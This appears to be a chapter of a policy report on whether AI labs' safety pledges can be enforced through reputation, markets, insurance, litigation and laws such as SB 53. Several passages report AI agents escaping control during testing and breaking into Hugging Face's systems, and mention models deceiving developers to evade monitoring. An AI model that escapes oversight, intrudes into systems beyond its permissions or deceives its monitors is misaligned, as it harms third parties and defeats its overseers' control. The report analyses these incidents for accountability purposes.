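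OpenAI decided to hold back its largest run until it had more evidence that its models were behaving as intended. This is the best candidate for a company restraining itself to its own disadvantage without an enforcer. The decision went beyond repairing a security hole, and OpenAI described the broader approach as extending past its current framework. But outsiders rely mainly on OpenAI's own account, and they can't tell how long the run would have waited anyway for ordinary technical reasons. Andrew Freedman, who runs the safety nonprofit Fathom, told Axios that OpenAI was making a legitimate effort to avoid releasing misaligned models. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute was less impressed, saying in Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) that human control "will take more than a unilateral temporary pause."

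The pauses show that a leading company can stop for a few weeks, but a six-month pause would be a very different test. OpenAI doesn't seem eager to pause that long alone. Siddiqui reported that at a staff meeting its chief executive, Sam Altman, had raised the idea of a voluntary pause coordinated with rivals, and the next day Amodei published his essay on slowing down. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* called for joint action by the leading developers and government intervention. By December the company was proposing shared limits that developers could pass only after showing that their safeguards worked. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) describes its reasoning that a company holding back on its own can lose ground. Anthropic had reached the same view ten months earlier, before it had paused.

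### Who is outside the pledges?

American companies often have China in mind when they talk about rivals that won't stop. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported in July that developers and policymakers feared a slowdown by American companies alone would let China take the lead, since its open-weight models were catching up. Anyone can download and run an open-weight model and remove its safeguards. The developer can't recall it, so a single release could permanently raise both *s* and *k*.

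Most of the leading Chinese developers have made safety pledges. Singer (2025), in *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises*, described the Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments that DeepSeek and sixteen other Chinese companies signed in December 2024. Only one Chinese company, Zhipu, had signed the Seoul commitments at the May 2024 summit, although the organizers had approached others. Singer found that most of the companies building powerful generative models had signed at least one of the two documents.

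The two documents share some language. In both, companies promise to test their models for severe dangers, to be open about what the models can and can't do, and to set up teams responsible for safety. The Chinese companies promised more on data security and included a line on open-source projects. They didn't promise to set danger thresholds and decide in advance what to do if a model reaches them, which is the central commitment in the Seoul text. Singer suggests that the Chinese government didn't want to look restrictive while it was relying on AI for growth.

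The text of the Chinese pledge is shallower, but the pledge may have stronger government backing. The industry alliance that led the effort takes guidance from a government ministry, and the think tank that announced the pledge belongs to the same ministry. Promises made through this alliance in 2019 and 2020 became the basis for Chinese regulations on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. A Chinese company that signs may reasonably expect the promise to become law. That gives it a reason to take the text seriously, which the White House signatories lacked, but also a reason to keep the text modest.

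Shanghai AI Lab, a Chinese research institute, had published a safety framework by October 2025, but Zhipu still had none that December, and DeepSeek had none in mid-2026. The lack of a framework doesn't show whether either company had kept the Chinese commitments, which didn't require the kind of framework that the Seoul commitments did.

But Anthropic's closest competitors, OpenAI and Google, have pledges of their own, and much of the competition that Kaplan complained about comes from them. Even if every Chinese developer signed the Seoul text, Anthropic would still face rivals that write their own thresholds and can revise them.

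## Do customers, investors and insurers punish a broken pledge?

Rivals have little reason to punish a company that breaks a safety pledge, but its customers and investors could do so by taking their money elsewhere. States rarely retaliate against a breach of a treaty either, and treaty scholars have long hoped that reputation would deter breaches instead. A common view is that states keep their treaties because they fear nobody will trust them if they don't.

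### One reputation or several

On this view a state has a single reputation, so breaking any treaty damages all its other relationships. Downs and Jones (2002) argued in *Reputation, Compliance, and International Law* that the damage is real but much narrower. The same state often has a good record under one treaty and a bad one under another, and its partners would be foolish to ignore the difference. The literature also has almost no examples of a breach in one area, such as the environment, ruining a state's reputation in another, such as trade.

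Downs and Jones explained this by changes in the cost of compliance. A state keeps an agreement as long as the agreement is worth more to it than compliance costs at the time. Other states can therefore learn from a breach only about agreements whose costs depend on the same kinds of events and which the offending state values no more than the one it broke.

The same reasoning works for a company. Suppose it values a safety pledge at $50 million a year and a contract with its largest customer at $500 million, and a shortage of computing power raises the cost of honoring each to $100 million. The company breaks the pledge and keeps the contract. The customer learns that the shortage cost more than $50 million, which gives it no reason to expect the company to break a contract worth ten times that. If the company had broken the contract instead, anyone relying on the pledge would have known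 that the company would break the pledge too.

The costs of keeping different promises also often have different causes. A rival's launch makes it expensive to delay a model but has little effect on the cost of keeping customers' data private. So a broken promise to delay gives customers no strong reason to worry about their data. Investors may even be reassured, since the breach suggests that management puts sales first. The breach should mostly hurt the company's credibility on other safety promises that competition makes expensive to keep, and few of the people relying on those promises are paying customers.

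The damage may spread further for an AI company than for a state. Downs and Jones made an exception for new states, because partners who know little about a state will read more into each thing it does. They compared this to a teenager who botches a website. A neighbor who has known him for years concludes only that he can't program, but one who has just met him may also not trust him to look after the house. The leading AI startups are young, and some have a dominant founder whose character may matter more than any "national character" does. Some also sell themselves on safety. An analyst interviewed in Morningstar's *Anthropic's IPO will be huge—and risky* called safety central to Anthropic's brand, so its customers might feel more betrayed by a broken safety promise than Meta's would.

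But even a company's well-earned reputation can mislead. Downs and Jones cite the economist Joel Sobel, who studied games in which a player's gain from cheating changes from round to round and its partners can't see how large it is. Such a player can keep its word while the stakes are low, then exploit that trust when they are high. A company that reliably publishes its test reports may therefore be no more likely than others to keep a pledge to withhold a model worth billions.

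A company can also dispute that it broke its pledge. Morse and Pratt (2019) drew on research on corporate public relations to explain how states respond to accusations, using the cases of Sweden and Israel, both accused of violating the rules against torture. In their account, a state first denies the violation or calls it an accident, then plays down its seriousness or recommits to the rules. OpenAI, xAI and Google all began with a denial when the Midas Project accused them of breaking their safety frameworks, and most customers won't study a framework to find out who is right.

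### What each group can see and do

| | What it can observe | What it loses from a breach | What it can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business customers | How well the product works, but little of the testing behind it | A lot if the product fails them, little if it harms strangers | Switch suppliers or demand guarantees |
| Shareholders | Accounts, risk warnings and news | Money if customers, courts or regulators react, though an early launch may bring in more | Sell, or vote if they have votes that count |
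| Insurers | Whatever they require before they agree to provide cover | The claims their policies cover | Charge more, set conditions or refuse cover |
| Staff | More than any outsider | Their good name, and perhaps the value of their shares | Object, warn the public or resign |

Staff are in the best position to notice a breach, and they are hard to replace. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) notes that California doesn't enforce agreements that stop employees from joining a competitor, and that more than 700 OpenAI employees threatened to leave in November 2023 after the board of the company's nonprofit parent removed Sam Altman as chief executive. Altman soon returned, which shows how much power staff have. But they used it to reverse a decision by the board that was supposed to put the company's mission ahead of its profits.

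So far, staff who leave over safety have tended to leave one at a time. Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* describes an Anthropic researcher who quit in September 2026, warning that the leading companies were "gambling with our lives." He was criticizing the whole industry, not a particular broken promise. If an employee quits because they want their company to slow down, their most likely new employer is another company in the same race. Employees paid partly in shares also lose money if a delay lowers the value of those shares.

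### Why harm to buyers counts for more

Trout distinguishes accidents that harm a company's customers from those that harm other people. Suppose a flaw in a coding model will cost each business that uses it $1,000 a year on average. Customers who know about the flaw will pay $1,000 a year less for the model, so the company has a reason to fix it. If the flaw costs strangers the same amount instead, customers have no reason to ask for a discount. The market therefore mostly can't make the company pay for harm to strangers, though liability law can.

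Whether the market punishes a broken pledge depends on what buyers know. Anyone can look up how often a chatbot invents facts, and companies compete to reduce that rate. It is much harder for business customers to predict the effects of using a model throughout their operations, because the systems are complex, the training data is secret and new versions come out constantly. But they can ask for a warranty or an outside certificate. By the time Trout wrote, insurers and startups had begun to offer cover for small and medium-sized product failures, so the market was at least starting to deal with this problem.

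The pledges in safety frameworks mostly concern harm to outsiders, so buyers have little reason to pay extra for a company to keep them. Trout argues that fierce competition further weakens a company's incentive to keep its pledges, because preventing a rare disaster brings no reliable commercial advantage, and a startup that misses its growth targets may not survive long enough to benefit. He cites reports of companies rushing their tests for dangerous capabilities or finishing them after release.

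Customers might still punish a company for a disaster that harmed strangers, if it frightened them away from AI altogether. Trout compares this to the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. But every company, including the careful ones, would share the damage to the industry's reputation. A careless company would suffer only part of the damage it caused, and before any disaster it can benefit from its rivals' good reputations.

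### Has anyone paid for weakening a pledge?

The obvious test of whether investors punish a broken pledge is an event study, which compares a company's share price in the days around some news with the price expected from the wider market's movements. This method can't be used on the most important case, because Anthropic had no publicly traded shares when it dropped its promise to pause in February 2026. Google and Meta do have traded shares, but a change to a safety framework is a small piece of news about a very large company, so its effect would be hard to detect.

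Anthropic's sales are a cruder guide. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) that the company's revenue was $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up 45 percent from the previous quarter, which he considers disappointing by Anthropic's standards. He attributes this to the products: customers disliked several of Anthropic's models, one had data retention problems, and OpenAI's Astra was impressive. He doesn't list the abandoned promise as a cause.

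Similarly, OpenAI had more demand for Astra than it could serve by September 2026, even though its models had broken into Hugging Face's systems in July. The break-in closely resembles Trout's example of a catastrophe that harms outsiders, in which a model escapes during testing and commits crimes online.

Neither case proves that customers don't care. Both companies were growing so fast that they could have lost a fair number of buyers without anyone noticing, and nobody knows what their sales would have been otherwise. Anthropic had also revised its promise openly rather than breaking it in secret. Still, any commercial penalty was too small to stand out, and executives at other companies will have noticed that.

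### Anthropic's flotation

Anthropic had no trouble raising money when it sold shares to the public nine months after dropping its central safety promise. It filed its prospectus on October 26, 2026, and its shares began trading on November 19. Investors bought about $81 billion of them, according to the Associated Press' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026).

Anthropic has warned prospective shareholders about the risks of investing in it. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* that about 94 of the filing's roughly 300 pages describe risks to the business. Anthropic wrote that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity." It added that its models now write much of its code and carry out some of its safety research, so a misaligned model could undermine that work. It also warned that it may become less able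 to measure how well aligned its models are.

These warnings exist to protect investors and are of limited use to anyone else. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*, complained that Anthropic told the rest of the public little about the risks they face, and called for a second kind of prospectus. Mowshowitz thought Anthropic had played down both the danger and its willingness to pay for safety, to sound like a normal company.

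He also read the filing to mean that Anthropic won't slow its development alone. It will let outside evaluators work inside the company, but it wants the rest of its proposals for slowing down to apply to the whole industry. If Anthropic now went ahead with a risky model, it would be doing roughly what the filing led shareholders to expect. They would have a better reason to feel misled if it paused on its own for six months, even though its safety policy leaves it free to pause.

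Unhappy shareholders could do very little about it in either case. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) sets out who has power:

- The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees are supposed to have no financial interest in the company, elects and removes a majority of the board.
- A company belonging to the seven co-founders holds a single share with 50.1 percent of the votes on most other matters, including the election of the remaining directors.
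- Ordinary investors get one vote per share, and some business partners get none.

If every other shareholder voted against the founders, the founders would still win by 50.1 percent to 49.9. Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of the people the company affects and its stated purpose of developing AI responsibly. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that this could lead some investors to value the shares at a discount.

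The structure protects the company both from investors who want it to cut corners and from those who want it to be more careful. A pension fund with shares in thousands of companies has an interest in preventing an AI disaster, which would hurt the rest of its portfolio, but it can't outvote the founders. The trust might act in its place. However, Mowshowitz reads the filing to mean that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, and he thinks the trust looks more like a body for good governance than for AI safety.

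Shareholders can still sell, and a low share price makes it more expensive to raise money and harder to pay staff in shares. This wouldn't have hurt Anthropic much at first, because it had $131 billion on hand even before the flotation. But by Mowshowitz's count it has committed to spend roughly $800 billion on computing power. It will therefore probably care a good deal about what investors think for years, and most of them will presumably be thinking about growth.

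### A buyer that punished restraint

In the clearest case of a customer penalizing an AI company over its limits, the company, Anthropic, had refused to give them up. It had loosened its terms for national security work but still prohibited the use of its Claude models for "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans." These limits were contract terms rather than part of its safety framework, but Anthropic had chosen them itself and publicly defended them.

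Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) recounts the events described in the court's opinion. In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told his department to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. On February 24 he met Anthropic's Dario Amodei and gave him three days to accept. Anthropic refused on February 26. On March 3, Hegseth formally determined that using Claude in the department's systems was a significant supply-chain risk, and three days later the department ordered Anthropic's products removed within 180 days. President Trump had meanwhile said he was directing every federal agency to stop using them.

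On the same day, February 24, Anthropic replaced its promise to pause. Within two weeks, the Pentagon had banned the company for keeping a different commitment, while dropping the promise to pause had brought no obvious commercial penalty.

A buyer may have a good reason to avoid a supplier whose terms don't suit it. If the Pentagon had merely bought from someone else, Downs and Jones would probably call that defensive, because it would be protecting itself where it expected trouble. They contrast this with a linkage penalty, in which states hit an offender wherever it will hurt most in order to change its behavior. The court cases are more or less about whether the designation was defensive or a linkage penalty. In August, a federal court in California largely sided with Anthropic and found that the government had retaliated against the company for its speech. On September 25, a panel of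 the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, voted 2-1 to uphold the exclusion under a 2018 procurement security law. The majority held that the Pentagon had "ample support" for its conclusion that Claude posed a security risk.

Anthropic asked the full court on October 13 to rehear the case. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), the company argued that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility or bad motive. It also argued that the secretary had skipped the notice and chance to respond that Congress requires. When Morse reviewed the dispute on November 20 in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026), the court hadn't yet decided whether to rehear the case, so the panel's ruling still stood. He thought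 a rehearing likely because the full court had reversed rulings in favor of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

The penalty may also affect customers who have no quarrel with Anthropic. Lawyers in Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors* advised contractors to consider whether to stop using Anthropic's products entirely. Anthropic warned in its prospectus that the dispute could cause "significant reputational harm" however the case ends, and that customers might delay purchases, buy elsewhere or demand extra protection in their contracts. This warning doesn't show that Anthropic has lost sales.

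Few customers can declare a supplier a security risk, as the Pentagon can, but any large customer might want an AI model to do something its developer has promised to prevent. The earlier model of keeping, breaking and revising pledges included customers only as people who might leave after a breach. But they can also make a pledge harder to keep, as the Pentagon did within days.

### Insurers as private regulators

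Unlike most customers and shareholders, liability insurers have a reason to care about harm to strangers, because they pay when a stranger wins a claim against a company they insure. Trout, who works for a company that insures AI, examined whether insurers could therefore act as private regulators. An insurer can inspect a company, charge it more if it is careless, require precautions, and refuse to pay if the company ignores them. It can also fund safety research or lobby for stricter laws.

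The difficulty is moral hazard, which means that people take less care when someone else will pay for the damage. Insurance makes the world safer only if the insurer's efforts outweigh this effect. The record is mixed. Studies of pollution insurance suggest that it helps to prevent large accidents, such as leaks from storage tanks, but that it sometimes makes small, frequent pollution worse. From cases like these, Trout derives the conditions in which insurers are likely to do more good than harm:

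- **Liability.** The company has to be legally responsible for the harm, since an insurer won't spend money to prevent a loss that it doesn't cover.
- **Room for improvement.** The market and the courts must be leaving companies too careless. This is most likely with rare disasters that harm outsiders.
- **Large policies.** People in the industry told him that policies above about $100 million get far more attention than smaller ones.
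- **A specialized insurer.** Firms that insure one industry get to know it well. Mutuals, which belong to their own policyholders, have an even better record.
- **Little competition between insurers.** An insurer that pays for safety research may lose the benefit to a rival with lower prices, and insurers entering a new market may charge too little in order to win customers.
- **A foreseeable disaster.** Insurers have priced nuclear accidents fairly well, but the attacks of September 11 caught them by surprise.

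American Nuclear Insurers meets most of these conditions. It covers only the nuclear industry, employs nuclear engineers, inspects power plants regularly and bases its premiums partly on what it finds.

Nothing similar exists for AI catastrophes. Trout found that ordinary business policies probably cover most of the small losses that AI has caused so far, but almost certainly exclude warlike acts, nuclear and radiological harm, and the failure of critical infrastructure. Companies appear to be able to buy at most about $20 billion of cover. Anthropic warned in its prospectus that the whole insurance industry might lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

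In 2025, Trout thought a $20 billion judgment could bankrupt several AI startups, leaving victims with only part of what they were owed. That no longer applies to Anthropic, which had more than six times that sum even before its flotation. But even in 2025, Trout was more worried about the race for market share, which insurance premiums alone may do little to slow.

Some invented numbers show why. If a company has a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of causing $20 billion in damage, a fair premium is $20 million. Safeguards that halve the risk save it $10 million a year. If a week's delay costs $100 million, as in the earlier model, that saving pays for less than a day of delay. If the chance were one in a hundred, the saving would be $100 million, enough to pay for the full week. An insurer would therefore have to rely on its other powers, above all refusing cover, which only matters if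 the company can't operate without insurance.

For this reason Trout wants the law to require insurance. His preferred version would make the major developers insure against catastrophes through a specialized insurer or a mutual, and would bar "pure captives," insurers that a company sets up to insure only itself. He doesn't expect such an arrangement to arise without government action. It would also do less to prevent misuse by terrorists and criminals than to prevent accidents, since insurers have struggled to reduce losses from deliberate misuse, which many safety pledges are meant to prevent.

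Compulsory insurance could, however, make it harder for companies to revise their pledges, a problem that neither school of treaty theory solves. If an insurer made a company's safety framework a condition of cover, the company would need the insurer's agreement to weaken it. The insurer would presumably object only to changes that raised its expected losses, so a promise about a danger that the policy excluded would be as easy to rewrite as it is now.

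## Can courts and regulators make a pledge binding?

Courts have more power than insurers, which can hold a company to its safety framework only if the company needs the insurance. A government that breaks a treaty can often ignore a ruling against it, but a company has to obey judges who can fine it, take its profits or stop it from selling a product. Judges usually can't treat a safety pledge as a contract, because the public gave the company nothing in return for it. But older laws against deception and carelessness can still give a pledge some legal force. Since January 2026, California law has required the largest developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish.

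### Four ways to enforce a promise

| Route | What someone has to prove | Use against AI companies by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Deception law | The company made a claim likely to mislead people about something important to them | California and Florida have sued OpenAI |
| Securities law | The company misled investors about something important, usually knowingly or recklessly, and they lost money as a result | Apparently none over a safety pledge |
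| Negligence | The company owed someone a duty of care, took less than reasonable care, and so caused harm | Many suits over injuries linked to ChatGPT |
| Undertaking to an attorney general | The company broke terms it had agreed with the state | OpenAI gave undertakings in 2025, but no state is known to have gone to court over them |

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against a company whose claims are likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that affects their choices. It doesn't have to prove that the company meant to mislead anyone. California's Unfair Competition Law is similar, and also covers business practices that are unfair or break another law.

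These laws can reach statements a company made voluntarily and outside its advertisements. In 2002, California's Supreme Court allowed a suit against Nike over letters and press releases defending working conditions at the Asian factories that made its shoes. The court treated these statements as commercial speech, which a state may punish if it is misleading. Nike settled the next year for $1.5 million. An AI company that describes how carefully it tests its models is in a similar position.

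A company that openly withdraws a promise before breaking it usually hasn't deceived anyone. The main exception is a promise that people have already acted on. In 2004, the FTC charged Gateway Learning, which sold the reading course *Hooked on Phonics*, after the company promised not to share its customers' data, then rewrote its privacy policy and rented out data it had gathered under the old one. Those customers could point to data they had handed over because of the promise. Anthropic's customers would find it much harder to show that they had acted on its promise to pause, because that promise concerned future models and the safety of the general public.

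Securities law protects a narrower group, investors. A shareholder who sues for fraud normally has to show that the company knew its statement was false, or was reckless about it, and that the share price fell when the truth came out. A false statement in a prospectus is easier to punish, because the company is generally liable even for an innocent mistake. Securities law can cover claims about safety. In 2022, Boeing paid $200 million to settle federal charges that, after two crashes of the 737 MAX, it had misled investors about the plane's safety.

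Anthropic has been exposed to such claims since it sold shares to the public in November 2026. But it told investors that its technology might threaten humanity's existence, so they would struggle to argue that it had hidden the danger. Shareholders also have nothing to claim if a breach makes the company money and never comes to light.

In a negligence case, the victim doesn't need to have heard of the pledge. The pledge is evidence of what reasonable care requires, and a jury may wonder why a company left out a safeguard it had called necessary. American courts generally admit a company's own rules as evidence without treating them as the legal standard, because otherwise the companies with the strictest rules would face the most liability.

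Negligence law can also apply to a company that never signed a pledge. Courts consider what other companies in the industry do, so if OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all apply a safeguard, a rival will find it harder to argue that leaving it out was reasonable. But if the leading companies drop a safeguard together, a victim loses some of the evidence that a reasonable company would have used it.

Some plaintiffs have already tried to use OpenAI's promises against it. In Scientific American's *Why I'm Suing OpenAI, the Creator of ChatGPT*, the plaintiff in a Hawaii case says he wants OpenAI to restore its commitment to spend 20 percent of its resources on alignment and safety research. A court may find that hard to order, since judges don't normally set research budgets. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker's Delusion Through ChatGPT* covers a more conventional case, in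 which a woman sued for negligence, defective design, failure to warn and unfair competition. She alleges that OpenAI called her report of abuse "extremely serious and troubling" and then took no further action.

Such suits could matter even if the plaintiffs lose, because a company normally holds most of the evidence about whether it kept a pledge, and a court can order it to hand that evidence over. A writer in the National Law Review expects plaintiffs in a group of consolidated ChatGPT cases to ask for internal safety evaluations, records of attempts to make the models misbehave, and documents about known risks.

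Attorneys general can also bargain for promises. OpenAI began as a charity, so it needed the attorneys general of California and Delaware not to oppose its restructuring in October 2025. In return, it accepted terms on safety. A committee of the nonprofit's board can halt the release of a model, and directors of the business must consider only the company's mission when they decide on safety and security. OpenAI must also give notice before significantly changing its governance.

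Officials who enforce an agreement like this don't have to show that the company deceived or injured anyone. The company also can't change the terms alone, so the agreement makes them harder to revise, which fines don't do. Penalties can also be large. In 2019, Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion over charges that it had violated a privacy order it had accepted seven years earlier. But officials need leverage to get a company to agree. They had it over OpenAI because of its history as a charity, but they have nothing comparable over Google or Meta. A company may also make commitments to settle a lawsuit, and OpenAI now faces several suits.

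### The suits against OpenAI

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on November 16, 2026, over the attack on Hugging Face and similar incidents. His office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it tested experimental models under strict control and constant oversight. It alleges that OpenAI actually removed safeguards during testing, missed or ignored signs that its agents had escaped, and failed to follow its internal policies. Bonta also says OpenAI has admitted to his office that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

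Stanciuc (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents*, reports that the state is seeking an injunction, the surrender of profits and $2,500 per violation. OpenAI replied that the suit "appears to single out" one company for a problem that every major developer faces. That may be a fair complaint about the choice of defendant, but it doesn't answer the charge that OpenAI misdescribed its own testing.

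Bonta makes two kinds of claim, which give companies different incentives. The deception claim depends on what OpenAI told people, so a company can reduce its exposure by promising less. The public nuisance claim covers conduct that unreasonably endangers the community, whatever the company has promised, so a company can protect itself only by being more careful. If California wins on nuisance alone, it will have a way to punish dangerous testing, but pledges will be no more binding than before.

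The investigation also shows how hard it is to check a company's conduct from outside. Bonta had the power to demand documents, which a private watchdog such as the Midas Project lacks. But he alleges that OpenAI responded with "a smattering of publicly available information," blog posts and redacted copies of messages.

A nonprofit, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), had already sued on September 29 over the same attack, on its own behalf and not for a class of victims. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*, LASST wants an order barring OpenAI and its agents from entering computer systems without permission, and it isn't asking for damages. OpenAI says the case is completely without merit.

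The suit relies on California's anti-hacking law, so it doesn't depend on any safety pledge. It also uses another California law, in force since January, that bars a developer from arguing in its defense that its AI caused the harm autonomously. No country accused of breaking a treaty has ever had that defense.

LASST's difficulty is showing that it has a right to sue. California requires a private plaintiff to have lost money or property through the unfair practice. LASST argues that its staff diverted dozens of hours from other projects to brief officials and the public about the attack, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026). This argument has some support, since California's Supreme Court accepted in 2023 that an organization can suffer a loss by diverting staff time to respond to a threat to its mission. Hugging Face would be the obvious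 plaintiff, but LASST's founder, Tyler Whitmer, told *WIRED* that there were "structural reasons" why it wasn't acting. He didn't explain them, but a company that hosts AI models may well not want to fight one of the largest developers. Treaty theory assumes that an injured party has a reason to retaliate, but here the most directly injured company has apparently preferred not to.

Florida's case is older and broader. Its attorney general, James Uthmeier, sued OpenAI and Sam Altman personally on June 1, 2026, mainly over harm to ChatGPT's users. The Next Web's *Florida becomes the first state to sue OpenAI* lists ten counts:

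- four of deceptive and unfair trade practices
- two of negligence
- two of product liability
- one of fraudulent misrepresentation
- one of public nuisance

Florida is asking for up to $10,000 per violation, according to PPC Land (2026). It uses OpenAI's public statements as evidence. University of Auckland's *Is OpenAI putting profit over public safety?* (2026) notes that the complaint opens with a screenshot of the company's page on parental controls. Tokenfeed, a less established site, reports an allegation that OpenAI gave safety 1 to 2 percent of its computing power after promising 20 percent. If Florida can prove that, the case would be an unusually clear test of whether deception law can enforce a pledge, because OpenAI promised a specific percentage.

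In September, a federal judge sent the case back to the state courts (Mealey's, *Judge Sends Florida's Suit Against OpenAI Back To State Court*, 2026). On September 28, Uthmeier asked for a temporary injunction to stop OpenAI from developing models without third-party guardrails and from offering ChatGPT to minors (Law360, *Fla. AG Seeks To Put Guardrails On OpenAI's Models*). The court appears not to have ruled on the request by early December. Such an order would go further than most of the pledges in OpenAI's own framework, because OpenAI would need outside safeguards before it could develop any model.

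A fourth suit starts from the companies' warnings. On November 12, four advocacy groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI companies under the Unfair Competition Law. LAist's *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026) reports that the groups want to halt further development. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) quotes Dario Amodei's estimate of a roughly 25 percent chance that the future of AI goes "really, really badly" and cites Anthropic's warning to investors about the limits of insurance.

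The risk of legal action could discourage companies from being honest. A company may be sued for deception if its reassurances to the public turn out to be wrong, and its opponents can cite its public warnings as evidence that it should stop. Companies should probably accept that risk, given how much the public needs to know, but their lawyers may still advise them to publish less.

None of the four suits seems to have reached judgment by early December 2026, so they haven't established that a court will make a developer keep a safety promise. They have led to legal costs and bad publicity, and have perhaps made rival companies more cautious.

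### Laws that require a company to follow its own framework

California's SB 53 avoids most of these difficulties. Since January 1, 2026, it has required companies that develop the most advanced models and have more than $500 million in annual revenue to write, publish and comply with a framework for managing catastrophic risks. A company that breaks its own framework violates the law, and the state doesn't have to prove that anyone relied on the document or came to harm. The state can also seek a penalty if a company fails to publish required documents, makes materially false statements or fails to report certain incidents.

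The company decides most of what it must comply with. It has to describe how it sets danger thresholds, applies safeguards, uses outside assessors and protects its model weights, but the law doesn't set the thresholds or specify which safeguards are enough. Ifrah Law's *New Laws for AI Developers* describes the duty as little more than developing a plan and committing to it.

The penalty is at most $1 million per violation. The law gives private citizens no right to sue over noncompliance, according to another article in the National Law Review, so only the attorney general can seek the penalty. At its revenue rate in the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic took in $1 million about every eight minutes.

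Late amendments had weakened the bill. A summary from the California State Assembly shows that legislators lowered the maximum penalty, which had been $10 million, exempted false statements that were reasonable and made in good faith, and removed contractors from the whistleblower protections. They also let companies keep their assessments of internally used models out of public view. Companies send summaries to the state's Office of Emergency Services, which keeps them confidential.

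Another amendment limited some kinds of reportable incident to those that cause actual harm. Under the final text, a loss of control counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. The attack on Hugging Face apparently injured nobody, so OpenAI may not have had to report it as a loss of control. A separate category covers models that deceive their developers to evade monitoring in a way that increases catastrophic risk, and some of the agents' behavior might qualify. But a law about catastrophic AI risk should make clear whether a company must report that hundreds of its agents broke into another company's systems.

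SB 53 also lets a company weaken a promise before explaining why. After a material change to its framework, the company has 30 days to publish the new version and a justification. In the model of keeping, breaking and revising, the law adds a penalty of at most $1 million for breaking a pledge, but only requires a written explanation for revising one. The large developers already publish explanations, so this requirement creates little extra work for them.

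New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, and largely follows California's approach. It will require developers with revenue above the same $500 million threshold to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours. California allows 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) lists maximum fines of $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

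Illinois's SB 315, which also takes effect at the start of 2027, will require large developers to undergo an independent audit every year from 2028. The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), identifies it as the first state law to do so. California doesn't require an audit. Auditors would help most in disputes like the one over GPT-5.3-Codex, where the company was the only judge of its own text, and much less when a framework contains no firm promises to check.

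The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is more demanding. Signing it is voluntary, but the EU's AI Act has required developers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce major risks since August 2, 2025, whether or not they sign. Signing the code is a convenient way to show compliance. Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine these developers up to 3 percent of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with annual revenue of $67 billion, about four times Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026, the maximum fine would be about $2 billion.

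The code is also stricter than California's rules. A signatory agrees to go ahead with a model only if it judges the risks acceptable under criteria it set beforehand. It must use independent evaluators unless the model is no more dangerous than one already shown to be safe or the company can't find a qualified evaluator. Whenever it changes its framework, it must record how and why, and give the Commission an unredacted copy within five business days. The framework must also stay in line with the state of the art. A company that removes an inconvenient safeguard would therefore have to justify the change to a regulator that can fine it.

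The American laws mostly require what the leading companies were already doing. Maginative's *Anthropic backs California's New AI safety Bill, SB 53* made this point before the bill passed, citing the Seoul commitments. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* found the same pattern across the states up to June 2026, where the most ambitious bills failed and modest ones that mirrored industry practice became law. Legislatures seem to have written down conduct that companies had already accepted, as Downs and colleagues suspected treaty negotiators of doing. The laws still add to the Seoul commitments, because a company above the revenue threshold now breaks the law if it fails to publish a framework, as several signatories did.

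### Why California used an older law

As far as is publicly known, nobody has paid a penalty under SB 53. In February 2026, the Midas Project accused OpenAI of violating the law over GPT-5.3-Codex, but no public action followed. When Bonta later sued OpenAI, the caption of his complaint cited the Unfair Competition Law and the nuisance statute, but not SB 53.

The older laws give the attorney general stronger remedies. SB 53 provides for a fine, while the Unfair Competition Law also allows a court to order a company to change its conduct. The fines could be larger too. At $2,500 per violation, 400 violations add up to $1 million, SB 53's maximum for a single violation. California courts have some freedom in deciding what counts as a violation, and in consumer cases they have sometimes counted each time a company exposed someone to a misleading claim. ChatGPT has so many users in California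 that the fines could be very large if courts counted violations this way.

SB 53 may still play a part in the case, since the Unfair Competition Law covers breaches of other statutes. SB 53 could also be leading companies to follow their frameworks more closely to avoid a dispute. From January 2027, state offices must publish anonymized yearly summaries of incidents and employee reports, which may give some indication of whether this is happening. For now, though, the most serious legal threat to an AI company over its safety claims comes from laws that long predate safety frameworks.

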